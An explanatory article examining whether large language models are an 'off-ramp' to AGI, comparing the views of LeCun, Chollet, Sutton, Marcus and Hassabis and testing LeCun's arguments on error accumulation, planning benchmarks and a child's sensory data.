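# Predictions that large language models are an off-ramp on the road to AGI

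## What does it mean to call large language models an off-ramp?

Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that build them expect better versions to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do whatever a human mind can. Several prominent researchers think this expectation is mistaken. The best-known image for their view comes from Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. In February 2023, he called the LLM an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used the same word a year later. Related views are held by Richard Sutton (a founder of reinforcement learning), Gary Marcus (a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning) and Demis Hassabis (who runs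 Google DeepMind, which builds LLMs).

These five people don't all mean the same thing, and some of the public quarrel comes from assuming they do. Their differences depend on how one defines an LLM, so it helps to know how developers make one.

### How developers build a language model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. A training program then looks up the token that really did come next and adjusts the network's parameters, of which there are billions, so that this token becomes slightly more probable. Over the whole body of text, training pushes down the quantity

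$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. A network that gave the right token a probability of 1 every time would score zero. (None does, because people don't write predictably.) Nobody has to label the data, since the text supplies its own answers, and for that reason the field calls the method self-supervised learning, or SSL. The network itself is nearly always a transformer, a design in which the model works out afresh, for each token, how much weight to give to each of the others it can see. "Scaling" means enlarging the network, the data and the computing budget.

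The model predicts a probability distribution over the next token, and a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This process is called autoregressive generation, which is why LeCun likes to speak of "autoregressive LLMs". According to Columbia Engineering, he has described next-word training as "kind of a hack".

A freshly pretrained network continues documents. It's not yet much of an assistant, so developers train it further, in large part by reinforcement learning (RL). Here the model writes a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, a scoring procedure gives the answer a reward $R$, and training raises the expected reward

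$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)].$$

The reward can come from human judgement. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) describes feedback from thousands of people and names the cost of employing them as a major bottleneck. The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. RL with automatic checks produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It matters to the rest of the dispute because it rewards a model for reaching a correct result, by whatever steps, whereas pretraining rewards it for matching what some person wrote.

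Developers then connect the model to tools. AAAI lists document retrieval, calculators, citation indexes and formal planning software, and current products add code execution, web browsing and image input. So "LLM" can refer to a bare next-token predictor or to a product with these additions, and an argument against the predictor may not apply to the product.

### What counts as AGI

The term AGI has no fixed definition either. It usually means a system that matches or exceeds humans across the full range of cognitive tasks, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. *New Survey*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's account of a poll of 51 experts, requires only human-level performance across "a wide range" of cognitive tasks. Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*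 (2025) takes human experts as the standard and adds that the system must be able to improve itself.

Hassabis sets a very high bar for AGI. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, quotes him as requiring all the cognitive capabilities humans have ("and I mean all"), including the creativity of the best scientists and artists. A system would have to come up with its own breakthrough conjectures, which Hassabis thinks is much harder than proving other people's.

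Chollet instead defines general intelligence as the ability to approach any problem and master it quickly from very little data. By this definition, a system with a million skills may have no general intelligence. In a June 2024 interview, published as *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether models trained on recordings of remote workers would still only be memorising if they had put all of those workers out of a job and were generating trillions of dollars of output. Chollet said yes, arguing that "automation is not the same as intelligence" and that memorisation can automate almost anything provided the work doesn't change.

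The world Patel imagined might well contain AGI by GovAI's standard, but it would not by Chollet's. Someone could therefore agree with Chollet about every technical property of LLMs and still expect them to transform the economy. LeCun tends to talk about "human-level" intelligence, which is a loose third standard.

### Where the phrase comes from

LeCun (2023) posted the thread *On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp* on 4 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The title is the thread's opening line, and he qualified it immediately. In upcarta's copy of the thread, he applied the term "off-ramp" to LLMs that "auto-regressively & reactively predict the next word", which he said can neither plan nor reason. But he called transformers pretrained by self-supervised learning "clearly a component of the solution", inside a larger system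 that can reason, plan and learn models of the underlying reality. He linked to his proposal for such a system and to an essay on why text is not enough to learn from, and ended by granting that present LLMs are useful and fun.

The clarification makes LeCun's claim considerably weaker than the slogan suggests. He objected to having a pretrained network generate one word after another without a surrounding system that plans, but he did not propose discarding the network. The off-ramp image fits this reading quite well, since a driver who takes the wrong exit has still made progress along the highway.

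His later wording has been harsher. In April 2024 he told The Next Web (2024) that LLMs were "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end". These are three different complaints, since "dead end" describes the technology and "distraction" its effect on the people working on it. He was milder in early 2025, when he told the news agency AFP, in a remark that Fortune (2025) carried, that human-level AI won't come from "just scaling up LLMs". By January 2026 he was calling the whole industry "LLM-pilled", and in an April 2026 talk that Brown University (2026) wrote up, he called the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS".

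Chollet's version, that LLMs are "more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI", came a little over an hour into the Patel interview, during a mainly non-technical complaint about the state of the field. He had just said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years", partly because it led the big laboratories to stop publishing their research and partly because the excitement over LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room".

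### Four claims

At least four claims travel under the one phrase. From weak to strong, roughly:

(a) Scaling up pretraining on text is not enough to reach AGI.

(b) LLMs with RL, tools and image input added are not enough either.

(c) LLMs will not be part of the system that eventually gets there.

(d) Work on LLMs delays AGI, because it draws money and researchers away from better ideas.

Anyone who accepts (b) has to accept (a). Claim (d) is stronger in that accepting it means believing the field is doing harm, but it doesn't depend on (c). Chollet, for example, thinks that LLMs will supply a useful part of the final machine and also that far too many people are working on that part.

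The five researchers fall on the scale about as follows.

- LeCun holds (b) and leans towards (d). On (c) his 2023 clarification is a plain denial, though some of his later remarks sound like assent.
- Sutton comes closest to (c), since he wants an agent that learns from its own experience from the start, and doubts that a model of human text is the right thing to begin from.
- Chollet argued for (b) in 2024, rejects (c), and has made the fullest case for (d).
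- Marcus holds (b), and wants neural networks joined to symbolic, rule-based methods, which leaves LLMs a possible place in the result.
- Hassabis holds (a) and a mild form of (b): he thinks "maybe" one or two more breakthroughs are missing.

LeCun and Chollet have both shifted, though LeCun would deny it. In an interview quoted by New Savanna (2026), he said that LLMs are not a path even to human-level intelligence and added, "I have said that from the beginning". The 2023 thread supports him as far as (b) is concerned, but his emphasis has changed. In his newer, angrier statements, he rarely repeats the line about pretrained transformers being a component. Kahn summarizes his Davos remarks as saying that "a completely different approach is needed", and a reader who knew LeCun's views only from that summary would assign him to (c).

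Chollet has moved in the other direction. In the 2024 interview he said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the spot to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. When Patel suggested that RL would soon supply the missing reasoning, Chollet called that an empirical question and said his intuition was that reasoning was the hard part. He later acknowledged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a significant breakthrough. He had also never wanted to discard deep learning. His preferred design uses neural networks to guide a search through possible programs. He told Patel that the field already had the memory such a system needs but lacked the intelligence.

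Claim (d) is the hardest of the four to test, since it concerns what would have happened otherwise. Chollet supports it by comparing the present with 2015 and 2016, when by his estimate a thousand times fewer people worked on AI but progress was faster because they tried more directions. He offers no measure of progress to check this against, and the figure of five to ten years looks like a guess. Half of the claim is about secrecy, which would slow a field down whatever its laboratories were building. LeCun's advice to young developers not to work on LLMs, which VentureBeat reported from a Paris conference, is weaker support than it looks, because his reason was that large companies already dominated the area and newcomers had nothing to add. Investors do fund alternatives to LLMs. LeCun's own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown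 University. That is very little compared with the sums going into LLMs, so the complaint about proportions may still be fair.

### The opposing view

In January 2026 the two sides spoke within days of each other at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to Kahn, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told an audience there that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" scientific research in multiple fields within two years. He also expected half of white-collar jobs to disappear within five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI was not at Davos, but Kahn paraphrases him as saying that we are already beginning to slip past human-level AGI towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all humans combined.

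Hassabis, on the same stage as Amodei, gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's. Kahn groups him with LeCun as someone who denies that LLMs are a path to human-level intelligence, but the quoted words don't go that far. Hassabis thinks present systems lack continual learning, better long-term memory and a few other things, and he expects AGI in five to ten years. That puts his view much closer to Amodei's than to that of someone who wants the industry to stop digging "the same trench".

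Neither Amodei nor Altman, at least as Kahn reports them, was defending pretraining on its own. Optimists had mostly stopped doing so some time before. Patel said in 2024 that his friends who expected AGI within a couple of years agreed that "scaling is not all you need"; they thought that RL and more computation when answering would supply the rest, and that adding these would be fairly easy. So the two camps now hardly disagree about claim (a). They disagree about (b), and any argument over (b) raises the question of whether a system with that much added is still an LLM.

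All of these people have something to gain from being believed. Amodei and Altman sell LLMs, and LeCun is raising money for an alternative. That is a reason to poll neutral experts.

### What the AAAI survey measured

The survey result that people usually cite comes from the AAAI's March 2025 report, in which 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) repeats the wording and the figure. Fortune took the result as support for LeCun's view.

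AAAI invited its whole community to take part, and 475 people did. About 20% were students. Two thirds (67%) gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research group, and just over half were in North America. Because respondents volunteered, they are not a random sample of AI researchers, and the people who train the largest models can only be a small part of the group. Probably not all 475 answered the question about AGI, because respondents picked the themes they wanted to comment on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose the theme of the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% chose embodied AI. If the share that chose AGI was also between 31% and 55%, the 76% is a percentage of about 150 to 260 people.

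O'Donovan and colleagues worry more generally that surveys asking researchers for predictions hide the uncertainty and disagreement normal in a science. They also cite work in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be less sure about it than those one step away. If so, a confident majority of mostly academic respondents is not obviously better evidence than a divided group of engineers, although the engineers have the stronger financial interest.

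The survey result readily supports (a), because LLMs are among the "current AI approaches", and anyone who doubts that scaling all of those will work must also doubt that scaling text pretraining will. Fortune's inference is therefore sound for the mild LeCun statement it quoted. Whether the result also supports (b) depends on what respondents took "scaling up" to mean. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, as the first reasoning models were coming out, and to many people the phrase still suggested bigger pretraining runs. Some respondents will have had RL and tools in mind and others won't, and the percentage doesn't show how many did.

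The question isn't relevant to (c) or (d), but another part of the same survey is slightly relevant to (c). Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques (explicit logic and search, as opposed to learned networks) would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning, but only 24.8% said at least three quarters. Most of these respondents seem to have had a mixture in mind, which is closer to LeCun's clarification than to his slogan.

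Researchers can doubt current approaches and still expect AGI. A few weeks after the AAAI figures appeared, Tech Brew (2025) reported on a different survey of AI researchers, in which 51% said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The survey did not cover when AGI would arrive or what method would produce it.

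## Why does LeCun say that predicting the next word cannot produce planning?

Planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal before taking the first one. LeCun says that LLMs can't do this, mostly because of the way they produce text, so a larger network would have the same problem. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) argued that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer, and that a model uses the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is. He also pointed to test results, on a slide headed "no planning!"

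### Error accumulation

Picture all possible sequences of tokens as a tree that branches at every token. Inside it sits a much smaller tree that holds only the acceptable answers. Each new token carries some chance $e$ of stepping out of the smaller tree. Suppose that this chance is the same at every token, that it doesn't depend on what came before, and that there is no way back in. An answer of $n$ tokens is then acceptable with probability

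$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$, this comes to about 37% at 100 tokens and about 0.004% at 1,000. LeCun concluded on his slide that autoregressive LLMs are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Under the same formula, halving the error rate doubles the length a model can manage at the same chance of success. For an even chance of getting through $n$ tokens, $e$ must be about $0.69/n$, which is 0.07% for a thousand tokens and 0.007% for ten thousand. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that gains in accuracy per step that look marginal on short tests can produce much longer successful runs on multi-step tasks. Exponential decay therefore sets no fixed limit on length unless something stops $e$ from falling. LeCun suggested a possible obstacle in the 2024 podcast excerpted in *Highlights from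 Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. He said that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of what people will ask, but that the remaining questions form a tail too long to cover. He may be right, but this is a claim about how models generalise, and the formula provides no evidence for it.

In the same interview LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". He could actually do without it. Let $e_t$ be the chance of a fatal slip at token $t$, given that there has been none so far. Then

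$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-e_t)$$

holds whether or not the errors are independent. If $e_t$ never drops below some fixed level, the product goes to zero exponentially, as LeCun says. If $e_t$ shrinks fast enough for the sum of all the $e_t$ to stay finite, the product levels off above zero. So what matters is whether fatal slips become rarer as an answer goes on.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk of error is concentrated in certain tokens. It divides an answer of $n$ tokens into $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, which carry a serious risk, and a remainder that grammar and context make nearly automatic. The paper supposes that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$, or stops growing once the main decisions are made, but its evidence for this is thin. The main measurement it cites is that about 9% of tokens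 in natural text depend on distant context, and if that share is constant, $k$ grows in proportion to $n$. The chance of a correct answer would still decay exponentially with length, only about eleven times more slowly. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in its model on a single benchmark.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) trained a small model to find paths through graphs, gave it the difficult first token, and measured how often it got everything after that right. The success rate fell exponentially with length, as the formula predicts, but it stayed very high because single errors were so rare.

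The assumption that errors are unrecoverable is the weakest of the three. Someone writing a proof can make a false step in line 3, then notice and repair it in line 10. If an acceptable answer may contain a repaired mistake, hardly any token rules out an acceptable answer, since the model can nearly always go on to write that the last step was wrong. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still states the problem in LeCun's way, saying that a model cannot roll back an early error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning. It proposes training models to erase such errors. A plain LLM can't delete a token, but it can correct a mistake in later text, much as someone writing in ink can cross one out.

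A model can correct a mistake only if it notices it. Sinha and colleagues tested a related ability by giving models both the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. Models made more errors once their context contained their own earlier errors. This contradicts LeCun's assumption that errors are independent, but in a way that favours his argument. Larger models were no better in this respect, though letting models write out their thinking reduced the effect.

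The formula also describes a single attempt. Arbuzov and colleagues cite work in which sampling several answers and taking the majority raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They count this as evidence against exponential decay. That seems wrong, because correct attempts give the same answer while errors are spread over many, so a vote would help even if every attempt obeyed LeCun's formula. But the result does show that a system can be more reliable than a single attempt by its network.

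### A check against time horizons

The formula makes a prediction about whole tasks too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, gives them tasks that people have timed, and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord observed that a constant failure rate per minute of human time fitted METR's data well. That is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Each agent then has a half-life, as a radioactive isotope does, and its half-life $T_{50}$ is its 50% horizon:

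$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad \frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \log_2\frac{1}{0.8} \approx 0.32.$$

If an agent fails at a constant rate throughout a task, the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant failure rate would have put its 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. Its measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which is 0.09 times its 50% horizon.

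Ord has since dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts that an agent becomes less likely to fail in any given minute as it gets further into a task. The change followed an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who used a Weibull curve, $S(t) = \exp\{-(t/s)^\kappa\}$, where $s$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant when $\kappa = 1$ and falls over time when $\kappa$ is lower. Hamilton found $\kappa$ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply roughly 0.48, but this estimate is imprecise because it relies on only two points read off a fitted curve. For a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, a constant rate predicts success 6% of the time, while a Weibull curve through the two Opus figures predicts about 26%.

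The data can't show that agents recover from their errors or settle into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that such curves combine changes in risk during a task with differences between tasks. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks and has a constant failure rate on each kind, with a half-life of 10 hours on the easy tasks and 30 minutes on the hard ones. Its combined 80% horizon is about 20 minutes and its 50% horizon about 97 minutes, a ratio of 0.21, although its failure rate never falls within any task. A wider spread of difficulty could lower the ratio to 0.09. Separating the two explanations requires running the same tasks repeatedly.

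The Opus figures rule out the simplest version of LeCun's argument, in which a single error rate $e$ applies to everything, but not a version in which $e$ differs from task to task. Human minutes are also a poor stand-in for tokens, since a model may write many tokens for one minute of human work. The figures don't suggest that errors lead to more errors. In a January 2026 interview with the New York Times, excerpted by New Savanna, LeCun argued that on complex tasks mistakes pile up like cars after a collision. That would make the failure rate rise with length and push $\kappa$ above 1. Hamilton found the opposite, though differences between tasks could be hiding some of the effect. The figures better support LeCun's complaint that present systems make too many mistakes. A model with an even chance of completing a task that takes a human nearly five hours still failed about one in five half-hour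 tasks. METR's horizons have lengthened quickly over the years, so developers have evidently not yet reached a lower limit on $e$.

### Fixed computation per token

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once to produce each token. LeCun told Fridman that the amount of computation that goes into an answer is therefore the size of the network multiplied by the number of tokens, whether the question is simple, complicated or impossible. People, by contrast, spend longer on harder problems.

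The yes-or-no question is LeCun's clearest case, because the answer is one token long. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), by Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, uses a harder version, in which an LLM is asked whether a theorem follows from a set of logical premises. No procedure can settle every such question in a time known beforehand, because the search for a proof may never end, so an LLM that answers at once can't have done the search.

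LeCun's argument is correct for one-token answers. But his own calculation includes the number of tokens, which a model can increase by writing out its reasoning. Reasoning models do this, and they write more when the problem is harder. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, took an average of 40 seconds on a set of simple puzzles and 111 seconds on the same puzzles with the names scrambled. Kambhampati's group anticipated this reply and answered that written steps change the original prompt or training. That is a fair point, but people who use the product don't mind whether it solved the original prompt or a changed one.

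Written reasoning is also a problem for the error argument. It makes the text much longer, so under $(1-e)^n$ it should make answers worse, but in practice it has made them a good deal better.

LeCun's answer is that writing things down is the wrong way to think. In July 2025, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that human thought manipulates a mental model of the situation, inside the head, and that nobody needs to write it down except in mathematics "or perhaps coding". A proper system would search for its answer. As he described it to Fridman, a network would give each candidate answer a single number that measures how badly it fits the question. The system would adjust an abstract representation of the answer, with no words in it yet, until that number was as low as possible, and a simple autoregressive decoder would then put the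 result into words. (His proposal for the underlying world model, JEPA, belongs to a later section.)

This is a reasonable research programme, but it's a weaker objection than the original one. LeCun used to say that LLMs have no means of thinking longer about hard questions, and now he says that they do so in an inefficient medium. The exceptions he allows, mathematics and code, cover a lot of what people want reasoning for. When pressed on whether LLMs would ever reach human intelligence, he replied that something will, and that by then "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore".

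### The evidence from PlanBench

The planning slide in LeCun's lecture cited *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that Kambhampati's group built from the kind of problem that planning researchers use in their competitions. The main one is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves coloured blocks one at a time. The prompt gives the four possible actions, their rules, one solved example and a new problem. In one published case, a yellow block sits on an orange one and a red block on a blue one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four steps: take yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. GPT-4 also moved the red block from the blue one to the table, which was unnecessary but harmless, and a program that checks plans step by step counted the answer as a success.

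The standard set has 600 such problems with three to five blocks. A second domain, Logistics, has trucks and aeroplanes delivering packages. The benchmark tests eight abilities, including checking somebody else's plan and replanning after an unexpected change. It also has obfuscated versions, in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of objects and actions. This renaming doesn't affect how a conventional planning program performs, but it does affect an LLM that relies on training text about stacking blocks.

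Early scores were poor. On plain Blocksworld, InstructGPT-3 produced valid plans for 6.8% of problems and GPT-4 for 34.3%. In a companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam et al., 2023), GPT-4 averaged about 12% across several domains.

Language models may struggle to fix their plans by checking them. GPT-4 judged only 58.6% of plans correctly in PlanBench, and in October 2023 the group followed up with *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023). A later paper, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, explains why self-critique might not work. People believe in it because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but that difference is irrelevant to a system that merely retrieves something similar to what it has seen.

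Kambhampati (2023) summarised this work in a thread about GPT-4's failures to verify and criticise its own answers. On 23 October, LeCun (2023) wrote that anyone who thought LLMs merely needed scaling up "must" read the thread, and that bigger models and more data would not fix LLMs' very limited reasoning and planning.

For about a year, test results seemed to support LeCun. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested the newer models and found that the best ordinary LLM, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain Blocksworld problems. No ordinary LLM reached 5% on the obfuscated version, which scrambles the names. GPT-4 solved only 10% even with the key for translating the names back.

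The same paper reported that the newly released o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the obfuscated ones, and 37.3% of a fresh set with random strings for names. It was still far from dependable, solving 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers altered 100 problems so that no solution existed, it correctly identified 27 as unsolvable and produced a full plan for 54. It cost $42 per hundred problems, against 44 cents for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a conventional planner solved every problem in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. In a longer study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), o1-preview solved 94% of Logistics problems and 52% of the obfuscated ones.

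LeCun's October 2023 prediction, read literally, is consistent with o1's improvement, because he had ruled out only size and data. As far as outsiders could tell, the improvement came from reinforcement learning and long written reasoning. His claim that the problem was "not fixable without a major redesign" has held up less well, unless reinforcement learning on top of an LLM counts as a major redesign. He could find some support for that view from Kambhampati's group, which called o1 fundamentally different in nature from earlier LLMs.

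The remaining gap then mostly closed. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% without help on four PlanBench sets, two of them obfuscated. But GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, and GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with a system that wrote the problem out formally and called a planner.

PlanBench had become too easy in any case. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models and conventional planners on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains, some with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and the conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem. The table shows how many problems each solved.

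| System | Plain names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 found one valid plan of 1,729 steps. If each step had a 1% chance of error, the odds against producing a plan that long without a mistake would be about 35 million to one.

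Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. On the other four, scrambling the names reduced the number of problems it solved by only seven in total. It was well behind the planners in a few domains, solving 16 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, while an older planner, LAMA, solved 34. The LLMs also used far more computing power. The test accepted any valid plan, and conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one. Even with these limitations, the results contradict the claim that LLMs "absolutely cannot" plan, which LeCun repeated to the New York Times in January 2026.

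LeCun could still defend the narrower claim that LLMs can't plan when nobody gives them the rules. All of these tests include rules for what each action requires and what it changes. Kambhampati's group describes them as problems in which the planner already knows every relevant fact and only has to deliberate. LeCun's favourite example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris, which breaks down into getting to the airport and catching a plane, then into finding a taxi, and eventually into standing up from a chair. Nobody supplies a list of rules for that, so a planner would already have to know how the physical world responds to its actions. LeCun thinks an LLM can't have learned this from text.

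## Does a child's sensory data show that text is not enough?

LeCun supports his claim that text leaves too much out by comparing the amount of data used to train an LLM with the amount a young child takes in. He estimates that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read an LLM's training text, but argues that a four-year-old has already taken in at least as much data, mostly through sight.

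### The calculation

The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức gives the figures in their current form. A typical LLM trains on 20 trillion tokens, and a token takes up about 3 bytes:

$$20\times10^{12} \times 3 = 6\times10^{13}\ \text{bytes} = 60\ \text{terabytes (TB)}.$$

By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes (MB) a second, the brain has received

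$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{6} \approx 1.15\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes} = 115\ \text{TB}.$$

So the child has received about twice as much data. LeCun used rounder numbers at a conference in Paris in July 2026. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he put all the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual input at about $10^{14}$ bytes each.

LeCun's margin used to be much larger. In his Harvard lecture of March 2024, he claimed that the child had seen "50 times more data" than an LLM.

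| | March 2024 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Training text | 20 TB | 60 TB |
| Optic nerves, both eyes | 20 MB/s | 2 MB/s |
| Child's visual input by age four | about 1,150 TB | about 115 TB |
| Child's lead | about 58 times | about 1.9 times |

The child's lead over LLMs in LeCun's data comparison has shrunk by a factor of thirty. The figure for training text is now three times larger, and the figure for the optic nerves is ten times smaller, because it allows 1 byte a second for each of 2 million nerve fibres instead of 10. On LeCun's 2024 figures, a child has taken in more data than an LLM after 300 hours, which is less than a month of waking life. On the current figures this takes about 8,300 hours, so the child overtakes the LLM shortly after turning two.

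### How much a byte of vision is worth

The lower figure for the nerves is easier to defend. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checked the older figure and found an estimate of 8.75 megabits a second per eye, or roughly 2 MB a second for both. That estimate seems to go back to biologists who recorded from guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and scaled the result up to the number of fibres in a human optic nerve. Chollet has put the real input of the visual system lower still, at under 1 MB a second, and others give a range of 1 to 10 megabits a second. Over four years, a child would receive about 7 TB at the bottom of that range and 72 TB at the top. The LLM's 60 TB falls between the two, so whether the child has received more data depends on which estimate is used.

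LeCun's argument may still hold if a child has taken in only as much data as an LLM, because almost none of the child's data would be text. But the number of bytes doesn't measure how much anyone could learn from them.

Vision is very repetitive. Two glances at the same kitchen are nearly identical. LeCun accepts this but replies that redundancy is precisely what self-supervised learning needs, according to *Model Distillation*, a data scientist's notes (Le, 2025). He has a point, because a learner can predict one part of its data from another only if the parts are related, and it can't learn anything from pure noise. But redundancy also means that 115 TB of vision contains far less than 115 TB of new information, so the more LeCun relies on redundancy, the less we can infer from his total.

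Text is unusually dense compared with visual data. "Water boils at 100 degrees at sea level" is about 40 bytes long. Reading it at an ordinary speed takes two seconds, during which the optic nerves deliver about 4 MB, nearly all of it about the page, the light and the table. The sentence is the better source for learning about boiling water, but 4 MB of visual data from a kitchen might be better for learning how a full saucepan behaves when somebody bumps into it. People rarely write down what every reader already knows, so text could be short of the physical common sense that LeCun cares about. This version of his argument is stronger and doesn't depend on the number of bytes.

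LeCun has more or less conceded that the quantity of data isn't the problem. He notes on one of his slides that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. In *Yann LeCun*, a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked him whether YouTube held enough raw data to learn how to be a cat. LeCun thought so, given some selection, and agreed that the amount of data was not the constraint. If volume were decisive, video models would have overtaken text models years ago. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that learning from video has turned out much harder than learning from text, because most of the detail in a future frame is unpredictable.

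A child blind from birth receives none of the 115 TB of visual data, yet still learns to talk, reason and find its way around a house. This is a problem for any argument based on how much data the optic nerve carries. LeCun can answer that other senses compensate, since he told Fridman in 2024 that touch has a similar bandwidth to vision and hearing a little less. But by those figures a blind child still loses more than a third of all sensory data, without a matching loss of intelligence. So grounding in at least one sense may matter a great deal, but the total amount of sensory data doesn't seem to.

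The calculation also starts at birth, which leaves out evolution. A foal walks within hours of being born, having seen almost nothing. LeCun attributes most human physical knowledge to learning, and says that cats "learn like us". He acknowledges that cognitive scientists disagree about whether babies are born knowing, for example, that the world has three dimensions or that hidden objects still exist. If babies are born with such knowledge, some of what LeCun credits to 16,000 hours of looking was present at birth. That would weaken the calculation, but it wouldn't help the case for LLMs much, because they don't inherit an evolved brain.

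### More data, or less?

LeCun often pairs the complaint that people take in more data than LLMs, measured in bits, with a second one, that people learn from far fewer examples. *What does Yann LeCun think about AGI*, a summary of one of his talks, includes both. Both seem to count against LLMs, but they call for different fixes.

If children know more about the physical world because they have had more data about it, then an ordinary learning method might do just as well on the same data, and developers should add video. This argument from data volume supports claim (a), that scaling up text pretraining is not enough, but it doesn't count against a transformer that also trains on images.

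If children learn more from less data, then the problem is the learning method, and more data of any kind is an expensive way around it. This efficiency argument counts against opponents of both claim (a) and claim (b), because adding tools or pictures doesn't change the method. But it doesn't show that an inefficient learner must fail, since a company that can afford 20 trillion tokens may not care that a child would have needed fewer.

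The numbers support the efficiency argument much more strongly. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition in training small language models, treat 100 million words as a human-sized amount of language. Twenty trillion tokens is about 15 trillion words, or 150,000 times as many. So the child receives twice as many bytes as the model, but 150,000 times fewer words.

The two arguments can be combined. Children may learn language from so few words because years of sensory data have already given them the concepts, so a few examples are enough to attach words to those concepts. This hypothesis is reasonable and testable. If it is right, a model trained on pictures as well as text should need fewer words to learn language.

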